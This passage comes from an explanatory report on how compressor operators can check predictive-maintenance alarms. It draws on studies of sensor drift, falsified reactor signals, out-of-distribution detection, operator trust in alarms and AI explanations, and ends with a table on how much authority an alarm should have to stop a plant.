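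A second channel can help distinguish a drifting instrument from a real change in the process. In Klymenko's simulations of a tank and a heated vessel, the second channel measured how fast the true value was changing. The software added up those changes and compared the total with the first instrument's reading. If the gap between them kept growing, the instrument was drifting. With one channel, the software attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the instrument and misclassified 176 as real changes in the process. With two channels, it attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument.

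Those results come from simulated signals and a second channel that never failed. When Klymenko added artificial faults to real recordings from a water-pump rig, without a second channel, detection fell from 96.3% to 80.8% and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. At that rate, the software would be a nuisance if it ran all day, so it is more useful as a check run only after the failure model has raised an alarm, which happens rarely.

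A recent calibration certificate is only moderately reassuring. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that instruments drift at different rates depending on use, surroundings and age, so one fixed interval is too long for some and too short for others. The paper's comparison of calibration policies uses simulated engine data and can't show how often a certified instrument is wrong. Recalibration can also cause an alarm. If a technician corrects a thermometer that had read three degrees low for years, the model's input will suddenly rise by three degrees.

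Vibration sensors can also fail at their cables and mountings. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates a detaching cable as an oscillation that quickly dies away. It leaves out a mounting that gradually works loose, a fault that is harder to simulate and, on a compressor, easy to mistake for wear. A technician can tell the two apart by holding a portable instrument against the casing beside the fixed sensor and comparing the readings.

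Operators have more reason to believe an alarm that passes this check. Suppose, with invented figures, that bad sensors cause 40% of the compressor model's false alarms and that the check finds all of them. In 10,000 machine-weeks, about 119 of the 199 false alarms would remain, along with the 45 correct ones, so 27% of the alarms that pass would be right. If a sensor fails the check, the vendor can rerun the prediction with a typical value in place of that sensor's reading. If the alarm disappears, the operator has little more reason to expect a failure than before the alarm.

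#### Falsified signals at a research reactor

Someone may also falsify readings. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could tell falsified signals from real events at Purdue University's research reactor, which is licensed for only 10 kilowatts. They inserted recordings of real shutdowns into data from a reactor at steady power, so that the reactor appeared to have shut down while it was still running. They falsified one, two or five signals at a time.

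A neural network trained only on normal operation predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead. The software raised an alarm when the average prediction error over five or 60 seconds grew too large. It correctly classified 93% of the seconds in the falsified records and caught about 81% of the falsified seconds. It raised false alarms in less than 1% of seconds during normal operation, rapid power changes and real emergency shutdowns.

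The researchers then checked whether related signals were still consistent with each other. For example, a control rod's recorded position should change only when the rod is moving. The table shows the share of flagged moments that broke each rule of this kind.

| Signals falsified | Neutron count against its rate of change | Rate of change against rod movement | Rod position against rod movement |
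|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutron count and its rate of change | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Those two and three rod positions | 0% | 24.5% | 94% |
| None (real emergency shutdowns) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the false count and the false rate of change came from the same recording, they agreed, so the rule linking them could not detect the falsification. Only a comparison with signals that the researchers had not altered revealed it. A compressor operator should therefore compare a suspicious reading with one that travels over a different cable and controller.

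Dahm and colleagues treat two consecutive readings that break a rule as proof of falsification and rule out an equipment fault. Their tests don't support that, because none included faulty equipment or drifting sensors. A jammed position sensor would break the same rule as a forged position. A broken rule still gives an operator good reason to distrust the signal, whatever the cause.

### Whether the model knows this operating regime

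The 18.4% figure comes from the conditions in which the model was tested. If the compressor is handling a different gas or running at a speed it has never sustained, the true figure could be much higher or lower. The operator can start by comparing the current load, speed, gas and weather with the training data's ranges, which the vendor should supply.

Checking each range separately can miss an unfamiliar combination. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, taking into account how the readings normally move together:

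D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of present readings, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each reading varies and how strongly each pair moves together. For two readings that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have correlation r, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose a compressor's load and speed have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is 4.2. If load is two above and speed is two below, D² is 80. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the method to wind turbines, takes its cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. For two readings, a cut-off of 9.2 would flag 1% of familiar cases. The software would therefore accept the first combination and flag the second, although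 neither load nor speed is extreme on its own.

The wind-turbine software then removes the readings it flags. An operator shouldn't discard an alarm in the same way, because a failing machine also produces unusual readings. The distance should therefore be calculated only from inputs that describe how the machine is being used, such as load, speed and gas composition, and not from vibration or other signs of its health. A large distance then means that the model's track record doesn't apply, and the operator has to rely on the later checks.

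The method assumes that familiar readings cluster around a single average. If the compressor always ran at either 40% or 90% load during training, the average is about 65%, and the formula would rate that load as the most familiar even though the compressor has never run at it. Measuring the distance to the nearest operating regime instead avoids this. The cut-off can also be wrong. In *Towards an approach to multivariate outlier detection for District Heating System data* (2026), most of the outliers that several such methods flagged were false positives, and experts had to help set new thresholds.

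Some vendors calculate the distance from a neural network's internal features instead of the raw readings, but those features may not capture what makes a new input different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network hadn't learned them. Similarly, a network trained to recognise worn bearings may have no feature that responds to a new kind of gas.

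The network's own confidence doesn't show whether a case resembles its training data. Li and colleagues note that a model can have low confidence on a familiar but ambiguous case and high confidence on an unfamiliar one. A compressor model may therefore display 90% confidence under operating conditions that were absent from its training data.

Their evidence comes from images, but results on time series are no better. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 13 data sets, which included handwriting, road traffic and epilepsy but no machinery. They trained networks on half the classes in each set and checked whether the detectors recognised the other half as new. Most did poorly, though methods that modelled the network's internal features did better. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that no training procedure can guarantee to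 detect all unfamiliar data without assumptions about what that data could look like.

*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) proposes judging each prediction by the model's uncertainty, the input's distance from the training data and the prediction's agreement with similar cases. Combining these signs should catch more unreliable predictions than using any one alone, but a small distance from the training data still doesn't show that the model is right.

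### Recent repairs and alterations

A new bearing, a different lubricant or a changed control setting can alter the readings of a sound machine, so the operator should check the maintenance log for work done around the time the alarm began. If vibration moved to a new level on the day of a repair and has stayed there, the model may be comparing the repaired machine with its old readings and flagging the difference as a fault. If vibration has risen every day since the repair, the crew may have fitted something badly, and the alarm is more credible.

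Models that use a long history of data take a while to adjust after a repair. Poland and colleagues' system reads 30 days of data at a time, so for a month its input mixes readings from before and after the repair. The vendor should know how long this period lasts for its own model and whether anyone has measured the false alarms during it.

A repair can also make a warning out of date. If the repair came after the latest readings the model used, the operator needs new readings before deciding whether to shut down the equipment.

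### Whether a known failure fits the readings

A failure usually affects more than one sensor reading. A leaking discharge valve on a piston compressor, for instance, tends to raise the gas temperature and lower the flow. If both have changed, the alarm has a plausible cause. If the temperature has risen but flow, pressure and motor current are all normal for the load, a blocked cooler or a bad thermometer may be more likely. An attribution can suggest which readings to check, but operators should compare the readings themselves.

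The fault a model names is weaker evidence than it seems. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) describes a network trained on three health conditions. If a machine develops a fault outside those three, an ordinary network still assigns it to one of them. A technician may then check the part the model named, find it sound, and wrongly conclude that the whole alarm was false.

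Similar past cases can help staff check an alarm, if they can find them. Löwenmark and colleagues observe that an analyst with a difficult case may have to search hundreds of recordings and notes for similar ones. They built an assistant, based on a large language model, that retrieves old sensor data, notes and work orders on request. An experienced analyst helped to evaluate it and found its support useful, but the results are preliminary. The assistant can't predict how a fault will develop, so the researchers treat its advice on urgency as a rough sign of severity.

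A match with a past failure should raise operators' confidence in the alarm more than a mismatch lowers it, because the ten compressors fail so rarely that the site's records will lack many of the ways they can fail.

### Testing before stopping

The checks so far mostly reinterpret readings that were already available to the model. An oil sample adds new information, because worn bearings and gears shed metal into the oil. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oil test costs €10,000, detects 80% of the faults that would cause a failure, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy machines. For simplicity, the calculation starts from 18.4%, the precision of all alarms before any other check.

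In 10,000 machine-weeks, the model raises 244 alarms. Testing the oil after each of them would give these results:

| Oil test (invented) | Failure would follow | No failure would follow | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Negative | 9 | 179 | 4.8% |

The same update is quick to calculate using odds. After the alarm, the odds of failure are 45 to 199. A positive test multiplies them by 80/10, or 8, and a negative test multiplies them by 20/90, or about 0.22. A positive result raises the probability of failure far above the 22.2% threshold, so the operator should stop the compressor. A negative result lowers it far below the threshold, so the operator should keep the compressor running.

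The test costs €10,000. Stops and repairs after positive results add €60,570 per alarm on average, and failures after negative results add €36,890.

| Response to an alarm (invented) | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Test the oil, then act on the result | €107,000 |
| Run on without a test | €184,000 |
| Stop at once | €218,000 |

Testing saves €77,000 compared with the better of the other two choices, so it would be worth doing at any price up to about €87,000. A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. With these figures, testing is the cheapest choice when the probability is between about 5% and 53%. Below that range, a positive result is too unlikely to justify the cost of the test. Above it, stopping at once costs less because a negative result would too often be wrong.

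The oil test also changes which alarm setting is cheapest. The stricter setting was much cheaper than the supplied one without the test, but with it the supplied setting costs about €3,120 per machine-week and the stricter one about €3,220, because the test cheaply rules out most of the supplied setting's extra false alarms.

#### When the second test repeats the first mistake

The calculation assumes that the oil test and the model make errors for different reasons. Suppose the vendor offers a second analysis of the same vibration signal. If a loose mounting caused the alarm, the second analysis will probably find high vibration too. It might flag only 10% of all healthy machines but half of the healthy machines that have already set off an alarm.

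A positive result would then raise the probability to 27%, but an operator who trusted the 10% figure would believe it was 64%. The average saving compared with keeping the machine running would fall from €77,000 to about €12,000. The owner should therefore ask for the test's error rates on machines already under alarm.

Other tests are more independent of the model, but each has limits. A hand-held vibration reading uses a separate sensor and cable, so it can expose a faulty fixed sensor, but it won't reveal that the model has mistaken the vibration of an unfamiliar load for damage. A thermal image shows hot bearings or electrical connections, but on a warm day the technician needs to compare it with an image of a neighbouring compressor running at the same load. Oil analysis won't reveal a fault that sheds no metal, such as failing motor insulation, so a clean sample is evidence only against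 the faults that the analysis can detect.

Staff who walk to the machine can notice leaks, smells, knocking or a loose bolt that no sensor records, but they will also be beside equipment that may be about to fail. Where a failure could release gas or throw fragments, the limit on danger to people comes first, so staff should inspect from a distance or stop the compressor before approaching.

### How much time is left

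The compressor may fail before the laboratory returns the oil result. Suppose the result takes three days and a failure is equally likely on each day of the seven-day horizon. Three-sevenths of the failures would then come before the result, and the average cost of testing would rise from €107,000 to about €152,000, which is still less than the cost of keeping the compressor running. If the result took more than about five days, testing would no longer save money. A fault that develops within hours would leave time for only a hand-held reading or a look at the signal.

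When the model predicts remaining life as a range, the operator should plan around the lower end. If the lower end is nine days and the test takes three days, six days remain to arrange a stop. The ranges that Zhang and colleagues calculated for aircraft compressors were wide early in the machine's life and narrowed towards the end, so an early warning may leave plenty of time but give little idea of how much.

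A prediction that falls steadily from day to day is only slightly more believable than one that jumps about. Successive 30-day windows in Poland and colleagues' data share 719 of their 720 hours, so neighbouring predictions would agree even if both were wrong.

#### Sending uncertain predictions to inspection

Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, proposes a rule for deciding when to inspect an engine. A neural network predicts how many operating cycles the engine has left and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. If the standard deviation is more than 15% of the predicted life, the rule calls for further diagnosis, even if the predicted life is long.

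Sharma has not tested the rule in use. All the engines were simulated, and Sharma leaves validation on real ones for future work. The paper also doesn't report how many engines the rule would send to inspection or what inspectors would find. Sharma did test a simpler rule that calls for maintenance when an engine is predicted to have 30 or fewer cycles left. On 100 simulated engines, that rule caught 24 of the 25 that were close to failure and raised three false alarms.

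Based on the published figures, the 15% limit seems too strict. The standard deviation on the same data set averaged 8.4 cycles, which is 15% of 56. At that average, every engine with a predicted life below 56 cycles would need an inspection, even if it clearly needed maintenance. Sharma recommends immediate maintenance for engines below 20 cycles if uncertainty is low, but the standard deviation would have to be under three cycles to avoid an inspection. This could seldom happen unless the spread shrinks a great deal near failure.

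The rule also covers only part of the uncertainty. The network learns how much results vary among cases like those in its training data. It doesn't measure how much less reliable its predictions are for an engine unlike any of them, so an unfamiliar engine could receive a confident prediction and miss the inspection it needs most. A plant that adopted such a rule would need a separate check for unfamiliar operating conditions. Inspecting would also make more sense when the predicted range of remaining life includes both values short enough to justify a stop and values long enough to keep running, since only then could the inspection result change the decision.

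### Why silence does not prove health

If no alarm sounds for one of the hypothetical compressors, its probability of failing in the next seven days falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%, but one failure in ten still comes without warning. A compressor with a slow fault may also set off no alarm this week and fail next month.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that a machine is healthy when the input is bad. A vibration sensor whose reading froze while the machine was healthy will keep reporting healthy vibration until someone notices. If a data link breaks, there may be no alarm because the model is receiving no data. The screen should therefore distinguish "no alarm" from "no valid prediction" and show when the last good reading arrived.

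Recall also varies by type of failure. Suppose a technician hears knocking in a compressor and, from past cases, puts the chance of failure within the week at 30%, but the model raises no alarm. If the model catches 90% of such failures, and its errors are unrelated to the technician's, the lack of an alarm lowers the probability to about 4%. If it catches only 10% of them, perhaps because its training data contained almost none, the probability is still 28% and the operator should stop the machine. The operator can't tell which case applies from the overall recall of 90%, and so needs to know which failures the model has been tested on before letting the lack of an alarm outweigh what the technician heard.

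## How alarms and explanations change what operators decide

After every check, the compressor operator still has to decide whether to shut down, and people's decisions seldom match what a formula would produce from the same evidence. Some operators stop a sound machine because the screen shows a warning, while others keep running despite a correct warning because the last four were false.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

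*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) separates two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing while the system is silent. An operator complies by stopping a compressor after an alarm, and relies on the system by cancelling an inspection because no alarm has sounded.

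The two responses call for different amounts of trust. In the invented example, a failure follows 18.4% of alarms, while no failure occurs in 99.95% of the weeks without an alarm. An operator who trusts the model equally in both cases will trust it too much when it raises an alarm, too little when it doesn't, or both.

Whether an operator trusts an alarm too much depends on the stopping threshold. If fewer than 22.2% of alarms are right, stopping for every alarm loses money, about €430,000 a year at the supplied setting. An operator who ignores all of this model's alarms may look stubborn but saves the owner that sum, unless a cheap test is available. Ignoring them would be a costly mistake if 60% were right.

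Relying on the absence of an alarm also has a cost, though it is harder to see. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives operators who fail to react as an example of over-reliance on decision support. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff on their daily rounds would catch 40% of the failures that the compressor model misses. If they gave up the rounds because the model rarely raised an alarm, the owner would lose about €73,000 a year at the supplied alarm setting and about €218,000 at the stricter setting, which misses three times as many failures.

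### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment at the University of Illinois that compared the two kinds of error directly. The researchers paid 32 undergraduates to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault.

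One group of eight students worked without help. The other three groups had an aid that gave a spoken warning when it detected a fault. One aid was always right, and the other two were right in 60% of trials. The students knew whether their aid made errors and, if so, which kind.

| Aid | Faults announced, out of 40 | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
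| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells faults from normal trials. It is zero for someone who guesses and rises as they report more of the faults and mistake fewer normal trials for faults. Students whose aid raised false alarms did significantly worse than those whose aid missed faults, and also worse than those with no aid. The aid that missed faults made no significant difference compared with no aid.

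Students with the false-alarm aid reported a fault after 93% of its correct alarms and 35% of its false ones, so they were checking the gauge rather than simply ignoring the alarms, and they were often right. Students with the aid that missed faults caught about 95% of those faults by watching the gauge themselves, which left less attention for the joystick.

False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. The false-alarm aid never missed a fault, so students had no reason to watch the gauge until a warning sounded. Yet before any warning, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that they were watching the gauge even when the aid was silent. They may instead have been bracing for the next warning, since one came in nine trials out of ten.

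An earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had similar results. It tracked the eye movements of pilots flying a simulated drone with automated aids that were either perfect or 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms made the pilots look more at the system gauges and less at their other tasks, although the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

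In contrast, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports that alerts prone to misses hurt performance, and that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved it. The harm from a false alarm probably depends on how much work it takes to dismiss. Some alerts may need only a glance, but checking the gauge in the Illinois experiment required mental arithmetic, and checking a compressor may require an oil sample.

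People also make poor use of good aids. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave participants an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their judgments. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a d′ of 3 (about 93% correct at a balanced setting) and displayed its level of certainty. Participants still used it so inefficiently that pairs of people working together did substantially better. Displaying a calibrated probability beside a compressor alarm therefore doesn't guarantee that operators will give it the right weight.

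#### What repeated false alarms teach an operator

The Illinois acceptance rates show how much money operators could save by telling correct alarms from false ones. Suppose the compressor operators stopped for 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the false ones. In 10,000 machine-weeks they would stop for about 42 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 38% of their stops would be justified. Compared with having no model, the owner would save about €800,000 a year instead of losing €430,000. Ignoring half the alarms at random would only halve the loss.

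The students could check the true state on a gauge within seconds, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. A compressor operator has no such gauge and gets little feedback, because the model raises about 13 alarms a year and, when the operator stops the machine, often nobody finds out whether the alarm was correct.

A few early alarms can shape an operator's opinion for years. At 18.4% precision, there is a 36% chance that the first five alarms are all false. An operator who then stops paying attention may be acting reasonably. If the vendor had promised that 60% of alarms would be right, five false ones in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so the operator would have good reason to doubt the promise. But if the vendor had said from the start that four alarms in five would be false, the same run would be unsurprising. Operators need to know the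 expected precision before the first alarm and to see a running count of alarm outcomes.

### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning. For hours afterwards, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. It criticised the number of alarms and how poorly the plant had prioritised them.

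Two documents now guide the industry on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, from an association of British equipment users, recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator in steady running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after an upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at 25 times that rate.

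These limits concern how many alarms a person can handle, so a failure model can meet them even if most of its alarms are false. On 1,000 machines, the invented model would raise about 24 alarms a week, far below the recommended limit of roughly 144 a day. But about 20 of those 24 would be false, so operators could still learn to ignore the alarms.

Averages also hide plant-wide upsets, when the readings from many machines leave their normal ranges together and a model trained on steady running may flag dozens of machines at once. A warning about the next seven days can usually wait an hour, so the owner could hold such warnings back until the upset is over. The owner would have to include warnings about the next few minutes among the urgent alarms and count them towards the limit.

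### Four groups in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether AI support helps people deal with a plant in trouble. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The participants ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, in four groups of 23:

- Group 1 saw every alarm and had procedures on paper.
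- Group 2 also used paper, but the system filtered out non-critical alarms.
- Group 3 had filtered alarms and procedures on the screen.
- Group 4 had the same as group 3, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a shortened list of steps suited to the plant's current state.

Each participant faced three scenarios. In the easiest, automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup while regulating a pump. In the hardest, a fault in the heat-recovery section set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field supposedly needed to repair the cooling.

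Amazu and colleagues analysed the results of 87 participants with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. The Bayesian network represents how the chance of success depends on the group, the scenario and what the participant did. The table gives the estimated chance of success.

| Scenario | Group 1: all alarms, paper | Group 2: filtered, paper | Group 3: filtered, screen | Group 4: filtered, screen, AI |
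|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Middle, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Hardest, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Hardest, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In the two easier scenarios, the AI system mostly made people faster. Group 4 reacted and recovered the plant sooner than group 3, and set off fewer alarms. In the middle scenario, group 4's adjustments were also more accurate and the fault had less serious consequences. But the share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in either scenario.

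In the hardest scenario, the two models give different results for which group did best. The Bayesian network gives people with filtered alarms and paper procedures a better chance than those with AI support (52% against 31%), while the regression reverses the order. One likely reason is that the regression seems to have treated the group as a single number from 1 to 4. In such a model, every step from one group to the next must move the result in the same direction, so group 2 could hardly have come out best.

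The raw failure rates give only limited support to the Bayesian network's ranking. Filtering the alarms made a significant difference (p = 0.034, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). Moving from paper to screen did not (p = 0.555), and neither did adding the AI system (p = 0.176). Amazu and colleagues don't report a direct test of paper against AI support. The experiment is therefore good evidence for filtering alarms, weak evidence that the AI system did harm, and no evidence that it helped when people needed help most.

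In the Bayesian network, which used only data from the simulator's logs, the number of alarms was the strongest predictor of failure, and reaction time didn't predict it. When the researchers added questionnaire scores for workload and awareness of the situation to the regression, awareness became the strongest predictor and the number of alarms dropped out. These results don't show that extra alarms cause mistakes, because the hardest scenario had the most alarms and participants who were losing control of the plant would set off more of them. Still, the link between alarms and failure is consistent with the benefit of filtering alarms, and suggests that an owner should count the alarms operators already receive before adding a failure model to the screen.

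Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Among 47 participants using the same simulator, AI support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. Some of these participants may also have taken part in the larger experiment. Feeling less burdened also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

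### When an explanation points to the wrong place

An explanation helps when it directs attention to the fault, but it can do harm when it points elsewhere. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) measured both effects in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Their participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, they saw a message stating whether an AI system had classified the mould as faulty. In half the trials, a red box also marked the place that had supposedly led to a "faulty" verdict.

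The researchers simulated the AI system, so they could control its mistakes. In 70% of trials, both the verdict and the box (or its absence) were right. In the rest, the system missed a fault, raised a false alarm, or correctly announced a fault but marked the wrong bar. The table shows how often the 30 participants in the second experiment made the wrong decision.

| What the system did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
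|---|---|---|
| Announced the fault and marked it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Announced the fault but marked the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Raised a false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. An earlier experiment with 30 other people and easier faults gave the same pattern with smaller effects. Across all trials in the second experiment, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

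Eye tracking showed why misplaced boxes hurt performance so much. Participants looked at the marked bar, saw that it was intact and then spent only 1.6 seconds on the rest of the mould, instead of 2.6. They looked at the faulty bar in only 54% of these trials, compared with 75% when there was no box. Many then decided that the chocolate was fine, although the system had correctly reported a fault.

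A maintenance crew could easily make the same mistake after checking only the part that an explanation names. Completing a fixed list of checks, whatever the explanation shows, would reduce this risk but use up some of the time saved.

A correct box lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points, and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. Boxes would therefore reduce errors overall, when the system rightly announces a fault, if they marked the right place more than roughly 45% of the time. On the SWaT water-treatment plant, ShaTS ranked the attacked device first in 14 of 21 cases, which is above that level, and SHAP did so in 6 of 21, which is well below it. The comparison is loose, because people would probably react differently to boxes that were often wrong. Müller and colleagues review earlier research in which the most reliable cues also did the most to discourage people from searching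 elsewhere.

The results for false alarms were more encouraging, as participants in this experiment dismissed them a second faster with a box than without, and made no more errors. The box showed them what to check, and the check was quick and usually conclusive. An explanation of a compressor alarm could help in the same way if it named a sensor whose reading a technician could compare with that of a hand-held instrument. It would be much less useful if the crew had to open the machine to check it.

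### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared three kinds of explanation: an if-then rule, a counterfactual, and a list of the most important inputs, much like an attribution. Their 179 participants, mostly students and paid online volunteers, judged loan applications with the help of a model's predictions. Each saw only one kind of explanation and made every decision twice, before and after reading it.

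All the participants saw the same four cases, and the model was wrong about two of them. Half read that the model was 96% accurate and half read that the same model was 63% accurate. Before any explanation, participants agreed with the model in more than three of the four cases on average, so most of them must have accepted at least one wrong prediction.

No kind of explanation significantly changed how confident people were in their decisions. Lists of important inputs reduced agreement with the model by about 0.27 cases out of four. The drop was about as large among people who had read that the model was 96% accurate (0.28 cases) as among those who had read that it was less accurate (0.26), so the stated accuracy may not have affected it. Chae and colleagues suggest instead that such lists may reduce agreement when people believe the model is less accurate, because the drop was statistically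 significant only in that group.

Counterfactuals were the only kind of explanation that significantly improved decisions, by 0.31 correct answers out of four. Most of the gain came from people who believed the model was 63% accurate, whose scores rose from 2.39 to 2.84. Yet participants were least satisfied with counterfactuals and found them the hardest to understand. They preferred the if-then rules, which had no measurable effect on their decisions. An owner who chooses explanation software based on operators' preferences could therefore choose software that doesn't help them decide better.

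The researchers ran 27 tests of this kind and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. One or two would be expected to pass by luck, so the improvement from counterfactuals (p = 0.002) is more likely to be real than the drop in agreement (p = 0.025).

They also report that people who believed the model was highly accurate made worse decisions before seeing an explanation, and suggest that these people trusted it too readily. Nearly all of that difference comes from the participants who received counterfactuals, who scored 1.70 with the high-accuracy label and 2.39 with the low one. In the other two pairs of groups, the scores differed by 0.12 or less. The larger gap in the counterfactual groups could be chance, or the explanations of earlier cases may have influenced how people approached later ones. A high accuracy figure could plausibly make people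 less critical, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

The order in which people see information also matters. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online volunteers to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed flight path. Everyone gave an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI was always right in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other.

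People who saw the background information made better judgments, both before and after the recommendation, and were better at recognising when the system was likely to be wrong. The compressor screen could follow the same order by showing the load, the weather, recent repairs and the raw trends before the predicted probability. That is easier to arrange for a scheduled weekly report than for an alarm, because operators learn the model's prediction from the alarm itself.

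### From students to a working plant

Similar studies in nuclear power also often use students. Abbas and colleagues tested software that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, using 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new nuclear operators. The software reduced both errors and decision time by 25%, which is useful evidence about trainees. There is less evidence from working staff in predictive maintenance, where Löwenmark and colleagues relied on one experienced analyst to help evaluate their assistant.

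Experience could change the results in either direction. Müller and colleagues note that in mammography, computer prompts helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse. A highlighted sensor may likewise help an experienced compressor operator less than it helps a student, and following it may harm the operator's performance more. But an operator who knows that a cooler fault can look like a bearing fault may keep searching when a student would stop.

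The larger difference between these experiments and plant work is time. In most of the experiments, an alarm or recommendation came every minute or less, and the task was over within an hour or two. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment met a fault in half of all trials, while the invented compressors fail in one machine-week out of 200. People who expect a fault every minute watch differently from people who haven't seen one for months. None of the participants would have had to explain a needless €200,000 stop to a manager or a wrecked compressor to the owner, and either prospect could affect an operator's decision more than anything on the screen.

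A misplaced highlight shortened people's search even in a simple picture. That effect should carry over to industrial crews, since a crew under pressure to restart a machine is unlikely to search more thoroughly. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, including the 93% and 35% used above to estimate the value of a discerning operator.

An owner can measure those two rates on site by replaying archived alarms to the operators who will use the model. Each operator sees the readings as they were at the time and decides whether to stop the equipment, first without the explanation and then with it. The exercise should include correct alarms, false alarms and a few alarms with a deliberately misplaced explanation. It should keep the real ratio of about four false alarms to each correct one, because operators who notice that half the cases end in failure will stop the equipment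 more often than they would at work. Ten years of archived data contain only about 23 correct alarms, and operators should skip any case where they remember the breakdown.

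## Deciding who or what may stop the plant

Replaying old alarms shows an owner how well operators judge them. The owner must still decide which actions a prediction can trigger without an operator's agreement, and should do so before the first live alarm. The owner may later allow more of these actions as the model's track record grows, or fewer when the plant changes.

### Five degrees of authority

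| What an alarm does | Evidence to require first | Reasons to withdraw the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Goes into a log that operators don't see | Working data links and an agreed definition of failure | Missing or corrupted inputs |
| Advises the operator | Alarm and miss counts from similar machines, and the local base rate | A process change that the training data don't cover, or far more alarms than expected |
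| Makes an inspection compulsory | Precision above the level at which the inspection pays | Inspections after alarms find no more faults than routine ones |
| Reduces the load automatically | Proof that a lower load delays the failure, and fixed limits on the reduction | A sensor fault, an unfamiliar operating regime or trouble on neighbouring machines |
| Stops the machine automatically | Precision clearly above the stopping threshold, too little lead time for a person, and a tested stop and restart | An unexplained stop, a bad input or any change to the model |

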